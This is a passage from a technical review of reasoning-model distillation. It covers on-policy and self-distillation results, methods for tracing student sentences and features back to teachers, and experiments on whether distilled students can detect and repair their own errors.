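where π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token, given the text so far. If the student gave "279" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.01, *r*ₜ is 4.1, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave a sound step 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.9, *r*ₜ is −0.6, and training makes the token more likely. The student gets this feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives all the tokens of an attempt the same mark.

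Detailed feedback should make training faster. HackerNoon's *Beyond Brute Force* describes a comparison in which a student needed 7 to 10 times fewer training steps to reach the level of a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, and used computing 50 to 100 times as efficiently. This second-hand account is only weak evidence for the size of the saving. The saving also depends on already having a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, so developers who have to train one first may save nothing unless they use it to train several students.

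### When students inherit only part of the teacher's gain

A teacher's improvement doesn't pass fully to its students. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then used it to teach two smaller Qwen3 models by on-policy distillation. On 120 problems from four contests held in 2024 and 2025, the teacher's score rose from 15% to 41%. The 1.7-billion-parameter student rose from 6.1% to 19.6%, and the 0.6-billion-parameter student from 1.0% to 8.9%.

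These gains of about 13 and 8 points may even overstate how much of the teacher's new skill the students acquired, because some of what they learned could have come from abilities the teacher had before its reinforcement learning. On a broader set of eight benchmarks, the students gained only 5 to 6 points less than the teacher.

The difficulty arises partly because the student writes all the training text. Before distillation, on 23% of the training problems, the 0.6-billion-parameter student failed all eight attempts while the teacher succeeded at least once. On such problems, the teacher's feedback is mostly on wrong solutions, so it rarely guides the student through a correct one.

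Reverse KL makes this worse. Suppose the teacher gives "wait" a probability of 0.6 at some point, the student gives it 0.001, and both give the remaining probability to one other token. Forward KL then pushes up the student's score for "wait" about 80 times more strongly than reverse KL, which scales the push by the student's own probability. On-policy distillation with reverse KL is therefore good at removing a student's bad habits but poor at introducing new ones.

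To address this, Chen and colleagues first sort the problems. Their method uses forward KL on problems that the teacher solved but the student never did, and reverse KL on those that the student solved sometimes but less often than the teacher. It skips all other problems. Within each response, it updates the student mainly where the two models disagree most. Of the methods tested with the improved teacher, this one had the highest average accuracy for students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but its pass@k results were mixed.

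The team also trained the same students by GRPO without a teacher, for one pass over the same 7,496 problems. This matches the starting model and the data more closely than Hu's comparison does. The amount of computation still differs, because GRPO needs a group of attempts at each problem and the new method needs only one. Chen and colleagues found that a stronger teacher was not enough to make distillation competitive. The teacher's guidance also had to suit what the student could already do.

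### When the teacher is a copy of the student

Several groups have tried on-policy distillation without a stronger model, and the results in 2026 have been poor. In this approach, called self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given information the student doesn't get, such as a correct solution. This separates the effect of the training method from the effect of a stronger teacher.

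Adhinarta and colleagues compared one such method, SDPO, with GRPO on programming problems that the models had not been trained on. SDPO's developers had reported better scores than with GRPO, but they had tested on the training problems, with some of each problem's checks held back. Adhinarta's team trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. Both methods started from the same models, used the same problems and ran for 200 steps. On the new problems, GRPO raised the scores of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Olmo-3-7B by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

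In science, SDPO sometimes raised scores on the training subject more than GRPO did, but it also lowered scores more on other tasks. Training on chemistry raised Qwen3-8B's score on chemistry questions from 41% to 78% with SDPO and to 69% with GRPO. Its average on biology, physics, materials science and tool use fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO.

The problem seems to lie more with the teacher than with imitation itself. Adhinarta and colleagues proved that, for a single problem with a right-or-wrong reward, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on an ideal teacher's responses and on-policy distillation from that teacher would all push the student's parameters in the same direction. The ideal teacher is the student with its probabilities shifted towards correct responses by the right amount. When they measured the update directions in Qwen3 models, self-distillation's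 updates were less aligned than GRPO's with the direction that would improve performance on new problems, and often pointed away from it.

Such a teacher may not need to see the right solution to be useful. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that the solution was not a hint. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 28.5% on AIME 2024 before training. After training, it scored 45.0% when the teacher had seen the solution to the problem at hand, and 55.8% when the teacher had seen the unrelated one. The unrelated example apparently changed how the teacher continued a solution, and the student learned to work that way.

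Other additions to the teacher's prompt harmed the student. Worked physics problems sharply reduced its accuracy and led to many repetitive responses that never ended. When Qwen3-4B's teacher saw only the problem, the student's AIME 2024 score fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. That teacher was the same model as the student and saw the same problem, so it should have had almost nothing to teach. Such a large drop suggests that the training procedure itself can be unstable.

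For the smallest student, Qwen3-1.7B, the unrelated solutions raised average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 49.9% to 55.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in twelve attempts fell from 76.7% to 75.8%. The same happened on two other contests. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that this student mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve, a pattern that Yue's study attributed to reinforcement learning. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter students improved on both measures, so the pattern depends on the student as well as the training method.

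Giving the teacher the answer can also weaken the student's checking. Adhinarta and colleagues, citing other research from 2026, note that a teacher that has seen the solution rarely writes "wait" or "perhaps", because it has no reason to hesitate. A student trained to match such a teacher becomes less likely to go back and correct its mistakes, even though it still has to find the answer itself.

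## What students' outputs and internal activity show about what was copied

Comparing training methods shows how much a student gains from a teacher's traces, but not which parts of its behaviour came from the teacher. To identify those parts, researchers have examined the sentences trained students write, the actions they take and the activity inside their networks. These studies isolate causes less well than experiments that retrain the student with one thing changed, but they show directly what a student does with a new problem.

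### Tracing sentences to a source

A student that meets an unfamiliar problem could carry on as its teacher would or fall back on its old habits. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a way to tell these apart, sentence by sentence:

1. The trained student solves new problems, and a program splits its responses into sentences.
2. The teacher, the original student and the trained student each read the responses. For every sentence, each model calculates how likely it would have been to write those words at that point.
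3. The researchers compare the three scores and sort the sentence into one of four categories.

Each score is a geometric mean over the sentence's tokens,

$$p=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ₖ is the probability of the *k*th one. Averaging stops long sentences from scoring low merely because they contain more tokens.

If all three scores lie within 0.1 of one another, the sentence is shared. Otherwise, the method compares the teacher's score with the original student's. The sentence is teacher-originated if the teacher was clearly more likely to write it, and student-originated if the original student was. If the two scores are close, the sentence is boosted, meaning that either model might have written it and training changed its probability, usually upwards. For example, scores of 0.7 for the teacher, 0.3 for the original student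 and 0.8 for the trained student make a sentence teacher-originated, while scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 make it boosted. To keep the categories distinct, the researchers set the margin for "clearly" separately for each student and benchmark, between 0.1 and 0.2.

They applied the method on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond to a 7-billion-parameter student of R1, an 8-billion-parameter student of R1's updated version, and LIMO-v2, a later version of the 32-billion-parameter LIMO. On average, teacher-originated and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text, so the students had not simply gone back to their old ways of writing. Teacher-originated sentences were especially common near the start, where the students analysed the question and planned their next steps.

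As a check on the method, the researchers scored a student of R1 as if gpt-oss-120b had been its teacher. Teacher-originated became the rarest category, so the label reflects something particular to the real teacher and not just the style of any strong reasoning model.

But the 70% doesn't measure how much skill passed from teacher to student. Boosted sentences are, by definition, ones that the original student was about as likely to write as the teacher. Also, in the 7-billion-parameter student, teacher-originated sentences became dominant once a response passed about 4,000 tokens, roughly as much text as its base model can handle. Beyond that point, the base model probably gave a low probability to almost any sensible sentence, which would explain why so many counted as teacher-originated. The other two students' base models can handle longer texts, and their responses showed no such change.

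Because the method averages over tokens, it can miss a new calculation in a long sentence, even though it can detect a new mannerism in a short one. Suppose a 30-token sentence contains one crucial number. The teacher and the trained student give every token a probability of 0.9, and so does the original student, except that it gives the number only 0.05. The sentence scores 0.90 for the teacher and the trained student and 0.82 for the original student, so it counts as shared, although the original student would have got the number wrong 19 times out of 20. Now take a three-token sentence that begins with "Wait", a token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.5 and the original student 0.01. If both give the other two tokens 0.9, the sentence scores 0.74 for the teacher and 0.20 for the original student, so it counts as teacher-originated.

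### Which sentences go with right answers

In the two smaller students, correct responses contained more teacher-originated sentences and wrong responses contained more boosted ones. In LIMO-v2, however, correct responses contained more teacher-originated sentences only in the early stages, and more boosted sentences later.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the habits each student had before training. Training strengthens those habits, and some of a small model's habits are not worth strengthening. When the researchers sorted the sentences by purpose, almost all the shared sentences carried out a step of the solution, while the boosted ones included more checks and changes of direction. A small student may therefore be doing more of its own checking without being good at it, like the students that kept re-examining an answer until they ran out of space.

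Size is only one possible reason, though. LIMO-v2 was trained on 800 examples selected to draw out knowledge already in its base model, while R1's 7-billion-parameter student was trained on about 800,000. Comparing them can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

The correlation also doesn't show that teacher-like sentences produce right answers. Students may write more like their teachers on easy problems, which they are also more likely to get right. Liu and colleagues came closer to a causal test by using their categories to choose training data. When a teacher had given several responses to a problem, they trained new students on the one with the most teacher-originated sentences. Across four combinations of teacher, student and dataset, this raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with choosing a response at random.

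Much of that gain may have come from length, because a longer response usually has more sentences of every kind. In the one combination where the researchers compared selection rules, choosing responses at random gave 56.2%, choosing the longest gave 57.9%, and using their own rule gave 58.7%. Length alone could account for about two-thirds of the improvement in that combination.

### Whether students spend effort where people do

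Researchers can also judge a student by which problems it writes the longest traces for. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that reasoning models write longer traces for problems that take people longer to solve. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, asked whether students inherit this pattern. The first idiom in the title describes someone who copies how people walk in the city of Handan and forgets his own way of walking.

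The researchers tested 14 models on arithmetic, formal logic, questions about relations between things, and everyday judgements about causes. The models were R1, its six students, DeepSeek's general model V3, and six ordinary instruction-tuned models matched to the students in family and size. For each model, they calculated the correlation between the logarithm of the model's token count and the logarithm of people's response time. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two logarithms rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

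| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 | 97.2 |
| V3 | 0.56 | 95.9 |
| Ordinary models | 0.53 | 85.7 |
| R1's students | 0.34 | 90.0 |

Human response times account for about 41% of the variation in length when the correlation is 0.64, and for about 12% when it is 0.34. Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that the students copied R1's verbosity but not its tendency to write more when a problem needs more work.

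Part of their explanation is wrong, because lengthening every response by the same factor can't lower the correlation from 0.53 to 0.34. They estimate that students use about 2.44 times as many tokens per right answer as the ordinary models, and argue that students lengthen every response by this factor regardless of difficulty. But multiplying every token count by 2.44 only adds a constant to its logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The students must have lengthened some responses much more than others, in a way that human response times don't predict. The figure of 2.44 comes from each model's overall averages, so it doesn't measure how length varied from problem to problem.

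The claim that the students lost a human-like pattern also needs qualifying. Most of R1's students started from raw pretrained models rather than the instruction-tuned models in the comparison, so they may never have had the pattern. R1 is also far larger than its students, and the study included no small model trained by reinforcement learning, so size is another possible cause. The study also always used each model's most probable next token, which encourages repetition in long traces, and this repetition would add tokens unrelated to difficulty.

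Matching human effort is a doubtful test of reasoning. The students were more accurate than the ordinary models despite resembling people less. People and models also find different problems hard. On the everyday judgements about causes, people scored 82% and R1's smallest student scored 47%. It would be sensible for that student to write at length about questions that people answer quickly, but doing so would lower its correlation with human times. A fairer test would measure whether a student writes more on problems it is likely to get wrong.

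Researchers also disagree about what trace length measures. In a 2026 exchange in *PNAS*, critics argued that long traces may be a performance rather than a record of real computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and to established dimensions of difficulty.

Comparing the students with R1 itself avoids the question of human effort. Hu, Peng and colleagues standardised trace lengths within each task and correlated them between models. The students used about as many tokens as R1 overall, but their trace lengths correlated with R1's at 0.32, slightly below the 0.39 for ordinary models. They had copied how much R1 writes overall far better than how that amount varies between problems. This is fairly direct evidence of incomplete copying, but it doesn't show that the reasoning in any particular response was empty.

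### The actions of a coding agent

Actions are easier to compare than prose, because two models can word their reasoning differently while doing the same things. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model that repairs software, with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study represented each run as a sequence of actions, such as searching the code, reading a file, editing it and running a test.

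The student had picked up its teacher's habits. On a scale where 0 means two models use actions in identical proportions and 1 means they have none in common, teacher and student were 0.25 apart, while different generations of the same model family were 0.52 apart. The habit that most distinguished both the teacher and the student from other agents was creating a file and then immediately running a test.

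These habits had little connection with success. The student's successful runs shared 0.204 of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs shared 0.193. That difference of 0.011, reported without a margin of error, is weak support for Oderinwale's suggestion that closer imitation could help such students succeed. A student can search, edit and test in the same order as its teacher and still write the wrong edit. The study also didn't include the student's base model, so it doesn't establish how many of the shared habits existed before training.

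### Internal features for checking

A language model represents each token it reads or writes as a long list of numbers called activations. To interpret them, researchers often train a second network to express them as a combination of a few "features". Each feature is a direction in activation space, and researchers name it after the kind of text that activates it.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) used a version of this method that describes two models with one set of features. It compared R1's students of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to their base models. Most features were equally strong in both, but some belonged mainly to the student. One was active where the student's text expressed doubt about its reasoning, such as when it wrote "Wait" after finding the point where a triangle's altitudes meet. Another was active where the student checked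 a computation.

These features affected what the students wrote. When Baek and Tegmark switched off features associated with words such as "wait" and "therefore", the students became much less likely to produce those words, while the base models hardly changed. Strengthening one feature made a student deliberate at extreme length over 5 − 1 and check its answer several times. But switching a feature off and measuring the probability of "wait" tests whether the feature helps produce the word, not whether it responds to mistakes.

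The names of such features can also mislead. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, collected features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features became active. The others failed further tests, in which a language model either wrote non-reasoning text that activated them or reworded real reasoning so that they were no longer active. Ma and colleagues did not test Baek and Tegmark's features, but a "self-reflection" feature that is active around the word "wait" may also be responding to the word rather than to self-reflection.

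### What makes a student write "wait"

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, traced what makes R1's 7-billion-parameter student write the word. In each layer, they restored the base model's version of one of the two main kinds of component, then trained a small network beside it to supply what the student had learned there. The reconstructed model's responses were about as long as the student's, and it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the student's gains in accuracy.

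In one example, the model had to add up all the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After about 1,100 tokens it correctly found 21 and 49, added them to get 70, and then gave "Wait" the highest probability as its next word. The researchers traced which features and earlier words had contributed to that prediction. Most of the influence came from features that simply promote words like "Wait", and these depended partly on features that respond to the prompt's formatting. They found no meaningful influence from the answer, 70, and no feature involved in checking it or representing doubt. Other cases looked similar.

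The 5,623 features of these two kinds made up 2.4% of the total. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, a difference of about two problems. Adding the features to a version of the student that rarely hesitated made it write "wait" often.

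This is the strongest internal evidence that a student can copy hesitation as a habit, because the researchers traced the cause and changed the behaviour by acting on it. The student may still do some real checking. The method covers only one kind of component, so a check carried out by the other kind, or by machinery the base model already had, would not appear as a separate feature. The student may also write "Wait" out of habit and then check its answer properly. The result covers only one student.

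The same experiment suggests that students learn more than style. After the removal, the reconstructed model kept most of its gains, so those gains did not depend on hesitation. Another model labelled a sample of the features and classed about 9% as specific to reasoning and 37% as technical content in mathematics, science and code. Hu, Ward and colleagues take this as a rough sign that much of the training's effect was on subject knowledge. But a category's share of the features is a poor guide to its importance, since 2.4% of the features controlled more than half of the length of responses.

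### Old machinery or new

If training on traces mainly draws out what a base model can already do, the base model should already contain some of the mechanisms its student uses. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found one in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran this base model on traces written by R1's 8B student and subtracted its average activations elsewhere in the traces from its average activations shortly before each change of approach. Adding the resulting direction to the student's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but adding it to the base model's activations had no such effect.

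The base model therefore already represented a signal that its trained version uses as a cue to reconsider, and training seems to have connected that signal to the new behaviour. The signal wasn't simply the word "wait" in another form, because the direction did not directly raise that word's probability. But it was present in much of the text, often without a real change of approach, so it can be only one part of the mechanism.

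Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) emphasise the new mechanisms that students acquire in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They built hybrids in which a base model wrote the text and a reasoning model decided when to intervene. Each intervention added one of 5 to 15 directions to the base model's activations to prompt a particular kind of step. On three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the reasoning model's advantage over the base model when the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when it was one of R1's students. Hybrids using the two smallest students gained almost nothing, while those using the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students recovered roughly 15% to 20%.

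Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. They acknowledge that their directions might also have failed to capture what distillation changed. This is a serious possibility because models trained by reinforcement learning write much like their base models, while R1's students do not. A handful of directions may be enough to reproduce a small change in writing but not a large one, whether or not the underlying mathematics is new. Low recovery shows that nudging the base model along these directions can't turn it into the student, but it doesn't show that the student reasons in a new way.

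*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) gives some evidence that the internal changes are useful. It models a trace as a series of switches between hidden states, and finds that these states are more clearly organised in reasoning models than in their base models. Transplanting the pattern of switches into base models improved their performance on hard problems, which a change of style alone would probably not do.

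### A removable habit of writing at length

Very small students can show almost nothing beyond the behaviour they copied. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. For each of three pairs of models, they made a range of teachers by blending a reasoning model with a short-answer model in different proportions. In each pair, the blends stopped writing long, reflective traces once the short-answer model's share was large enough.

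Students of the blends that still wrote such traces shared between 5 and 8 of the 16 main directions in which training had changed each part of the network. These shared directions were largely absent in students of the other blends. Removing them from students of the pure reasoning models reduced the frequency of words such as "wait" by at least 90%. Average response length on MATH-500 fell from 4,820 tokens to 1,075, and accuracy rose from 13.9% to 24.7%.

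The researchers also added the shared directions, at double strength, to students of the short-answer models. These students began to write "wait" early in their responses but finished at most 23% of them. Adding the directions apparently made the students keep going without giving them the ability to stop, although the students from which the directions were taken often failed to finish too.

The location is only approximate, because removing the strongest directions in the student's training, whether shared or not, worked nearly as well in five of the nine combinations of teacher and student. Length and reflection also declined together in most of the teachers, so the experiment could only partly separate them, and in just one of the three pairs.

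These students had averaged 26.9% before any training, so the long traces had made them worse, and removing the shared directions reversed most of the decline. Kim and colleagues' smaller students had learned to write "wait" but little else, so there was no new skill to locate. R1's 7-billion-parameter student had also learned to write "wait", but it had improved a great deal with training, and it kept most of that gain when Hu, Ward and colleagues removed its hesitation.

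## Tests of whether students can check the reasoning they produce

R1's 7-billion-parameter student lost little accuracy when researchers removed most of its hesitation, so its habit of writing "wait" contributed little to its scores. This result doesn't show whether the student can tell a right answer from a wrong one. It might hesitate at random but still recognise an error when it looks at one, or it might recognise errors but be unable to fix them.

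### Four abilities

To check its reasoning, a student has to start a check (which may mean only writing "let me verify"), detect any error, repair it, and leave correct work alone. It can have some of these four abilities without the others.

A simple formula connects the last three to the student's score:

$$\text{final accuracy} = p(1-f) + (1-p)hr$$

Here *p* is the share of first answers that are right, *f* is the rate at which the student abandons right answers, *h* is the rate at which it detects wrong ones, and *r* is the rate at which it repairs the errors it detects. Suppose 60% of first answers are right, and the student abandons 2% of those, detects 10% of the wrong ones and repairs half of the errors it detects. Its final accuracy is then 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 60.8%, so checking adds 0.8 percentage points.

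If the same student had started with a score of 90%, checking would have lowered it to 88.7%, because the student would have had more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. The formula does not include the student's tendency to start checks.

Detection is hard partly because an error often shows up later than the step that caused it, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. In R1's problem about the sum of square roots, the last step is to find an *n* that makes *n*⁴ + 289 a perfect square. A student that had miscalculated 17² as 279 would look for an *n* that makes *n*⁴ + 279 a perfect square, and there isn't one. Every line of that search could be correct, so the student would have to infer from the lack of an answer that something was wrong, then go back several steps to find the mistake.

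### How often reflection changes an answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model's answers change as it reflects, whereas counting words such as "wait" measures only how often a student starts a check. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and had a language model mark every line that stated a candidate answer. People who reviewed 100 of the traces accepted 94% of the marks. A program then compared each candidate with the known answer to see whether the reflection between two candidates had kept the earlier answer, corrected it, or replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

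Over 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

These percentages understate how well the models check their answers. Most of the models got about 80% of problems right at the first attempt, and even a perfect checker would only confirm those answers. A model that states a right answer six times also adds five confirmations to the count, while a successful repair adds only one correction. The next table gives a more informative comparison, between the accuracy of the first candidate answer and that of the final answer, averaged over the five benchmarks. The last column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong, which gives the proportion of errors that reflection removed, after subtracting the right answers it made wrong.

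| Model | Main training | First answer (%) | Final answer (%) | Errors removed, net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's student, Qwen 7B | Distillation | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 |
| R1's student, Llama 8B | Distillation | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7 |
| R1-0528's student, Qwen3 8B | Distillation | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | Reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11 |
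| gpt-oss-20b | Reinforcement learning | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 |
| Magistral-Small | Reinforcement learning | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 |
| R1-0528 | Reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 |

Kang and colleagues report gains of 1.4 to 3.5 points and see the same pattern in distilled and RL-trained models. The two groups gained a similar number of points, but the three students distilled from R1 and R1-0528 started with more errors than most of the others. They corrected a smaller proportion of those errors than the RL-trained models did, even though the problems the RL-trained models got wrong were probably harder.

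Qwen3-8B is the exception among the distilled models. Reflection removed 19% of its errors, but only 8% of the errors of R1-0528's student, which was trained from the same pretrained model. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models partly by on-policy distillation, which in theory should help a model recover from its mistakes. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that on-policy distillation explains the difference.

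Some of the repairs may not have corrected any reasoning. On the two AIME contests, where every answer is a whole number, R1's 7-billion-parameter student rose only from 43.6% to 43.8%. Most of its overall gain came from MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, where an answer can be an expression or a list. On those problems, a first answer might be marked wrong for being incomplete or badly written, and the student could then fix it by restating it properly.

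The method also can't detect errors that the model catches before it states a candidate answer, and about 85% of the text written by R1's 7-billion-parameter student came before that point. A student that wrote "wait, 17² is 289" halfway through a calculation would get credit for a good first answer, not for a good check. The results therefore cover only how well students re-examine answers they have already stated.

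### Training on more reflection

Kang and colleagues then tested what students learn from the reflection in their teachers' traces. They selected traces in which the teacher reached the correct answer more than six times, and made six versions of each by cutting it after each of its first six candidate answers. The teacher then wrote a final answer from the point of the cut, so that no trace stopped abruptly. This produced six training sets, one for each cutoff, with 28 million tokens each. Because traces with more reflection are longer, the set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 problems, while the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405.

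The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, students trained on the most reflective traces scored about 4 points higher on average than students trained on the least reflective ones. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and reflection for 0.3, although the students wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem. With R1 as the teacher, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and reflection for 1.15.

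Kang and colleagues suggest that reflection shows the student several ways of solving the same problem. If so, the check in a teacher's trace helps the student mainly as another worked solution.

This experiment was unlikely to teach the students to repair errors, because the selected traces reached the right answer so many times that most of their reflection must have only confirmed it. To address this, a second experiment used about 6,000 problems for which the researchers had one trace where Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong answer and another where it only confirmed right ones. They mixed the two kinds in five proportions, from no corrective traces to all corrective.

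The share of corrective traces in the training data made little difference. After a wrong answer, the Llama student's next candidate was right 5.0% of the time when it had trained on no corrective traces and 5.3% when it had trained only on them. For the Qwen student, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. Overall accuracy also barely changed.

This is the most direct evidence that students don't learn to repair errors by reading about a teacher's repairs. It fits the theoretical concern that a student's mistakes differ from its teacher's. Reinforcement learning did little to help. Kang and colleagues compared two distilled models with versions that had gone on to reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

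### What prompts a student to check

If students seldom find errors when they reflect, something other than errors may prompt the reflection. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, propose that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, and reflects more when its reasoning leads to a different answer. They measured the guess by having each model answer 64 times without reasoning.

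These guesses were poor. R1's 14-billion-parameter student got 17% of a set of letter-counting questions right by guessing and 73% by reasoning. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over its guesses solved no problems, so a guess that conflicted with the reasoning was little evidence that the reasoning was wrong. Yet the student wrote 43% more on the half of the AIME problems where its guesses were furthest from its final answer. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because guesses can be further off when the answer is a larger number, and those problems may differ in other ways.

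An intervention by Dang and colleagues gives better evidence. They deleted the question from the student's prompt as soon as the student first stated an answer in its trace, so that it could no longer compare its answer with a first impression. The text after that point became 31% to 53% shorter on the tasks they report. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 73.4% to 72.9% on letter-counting in Chinese and rising from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem. Checking an answer should usually require the question, so much of the reflection that disappeared was apparently not a real check.

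### Errors planted in a trace

Researchers can test detection more directly by putting an error into a student's trace and seeing how the student continues. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution with an arithmetic slip, such as 3 + 4 = 6. Three of R1's students and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B then continued from there.

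R1's students almost never corrected the slip in their traces, doing so in less than 6% of GSM8K cases. But in 55% to 78% of cases, they finished the trace with a wrong result and then gave the right answer in the written solution. For example, the 32-billion-parameter student ended one trace with $20 and then gave the correct answer, $18. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected the error openly in 43% of the GSM8K cases and 82% of the MATH-500 cases.

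Phan and colleagues interpret the silent recoveries as a hidden ability to detect errors, but a simpler possibility is that the students recalculate. After a trace, these students write the solution out again from the start, and one that recomputes 3 + 4 will get 7 whether or not it detected that the earlier 6 was wrong. The researchers tried to rule out a fresh solution in two ways, by hiding the question and by making the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent recoveries still occurred, but neither test excludes recalculation, because the student could redo the sums in the trace.

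Their stronger evidence comes from the student's activations. They averaged these over runs that recovered from a planted error, then subtracted the average over runs without an error. In the 32-billion-parameter student, the resulting direction promoted words such as "Wait" and "however". Adding it to the activations made models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. So the models represent something related to error, and they could use it more than they normally do.

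Natural errors are a harder test than planted ones. When R1's 8-billion-parameter student solved GSM8K problems without interference, its trace ended in a wrong result 17.5% of the time, and it recovered in about one in nine of those cases. The larger students did no better. GPT-5's errors were on problems that the students could mostly solve, but a student tends to make its own errors where it lacks the knowledge or skill it would need to notice them. Tests with planted errors therefore probably overestimate how well students catch their own errors.

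Even a step that corrects an earlier one can be wrong. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, a 2026 audit of a distilled medical model, sorted the steps of its traces by purpose and counted the errors in each group. After distillation, the model's final answers were more accurate, but 62% of the steps proposing a diagnosis were wrong, up from 31% before. Error rates rose by 16 to 20 points in the other groups, including corrections and backtracking.

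### Information that students do not use

A student's activations may also contain information about whether its answers are right that its traces don't show. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in five of R1's students. They divided each trace into stretches that ended in a candidate answer, and recorded the student's activations at the end of each stretch. They then trained a probe, a very small network, to predict from those activations whether the answer was right.

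The usual score for such a probe is the AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For R1's 8-billion-parameter student, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on three sets of math problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For the 32-billion-parameter student, it scored above 0.9 on AIME.

The student did not act on this information and kept re-examining answers that its activations already indicated were correct. Zhang and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter student on MATH-500 and stopped each trace once the probe's confidence in an answer reached 85%. Accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full traces, and the student generated 24% fewer tokens. A stricter threshold reduced tokens by 19% with no change in accuracy.

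The probe may be detecting something less specific than whether an answer is correct. Its predictions were already better than chance a tenth of the way into a stretch of reasoning, long before the answer appeared, so part of the signal could be whether the problem is easy for the student. Probes trained on mathematics also did poorly on logic puzzles, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.63. The probe learned from the known answers to about a thousand problems, and the student doesn't have such answers when it is working. Stopping early saved computation but corrected no wrong answers, so the experiment is evidence only about leaving right answers alone.

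It is unclear whether training on traces put the information there. A probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same family and size. But DeepSeek started from a different model, and the Instruct model's solutions were short, so the comparison doesn't measure what changed in training. Some of the components used for checking may predate that training. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) disabled checking in a model trained on the Countdown game by switching off as few as three attention heads, and they found similar components in its base model.

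### Right answers spoiled by a second look

Asking a model to reconsider its answers can spoil more of them than it fixes. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several prompting methods on models including R1 itself, and counted how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong.

On Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, R1 solved 84.7% of the problems at first. It then criticised and revised its own answers using a method called Self-Refine. R1 fixed about a third of its wrong answers (*hr* = 0.33) but replaced 45% of its right ones with wrong ones (*f* = 0.45), so its score fell to 52.0%. On AIME 2025, the same method corrected six wrong answers but made four right ones wrong.

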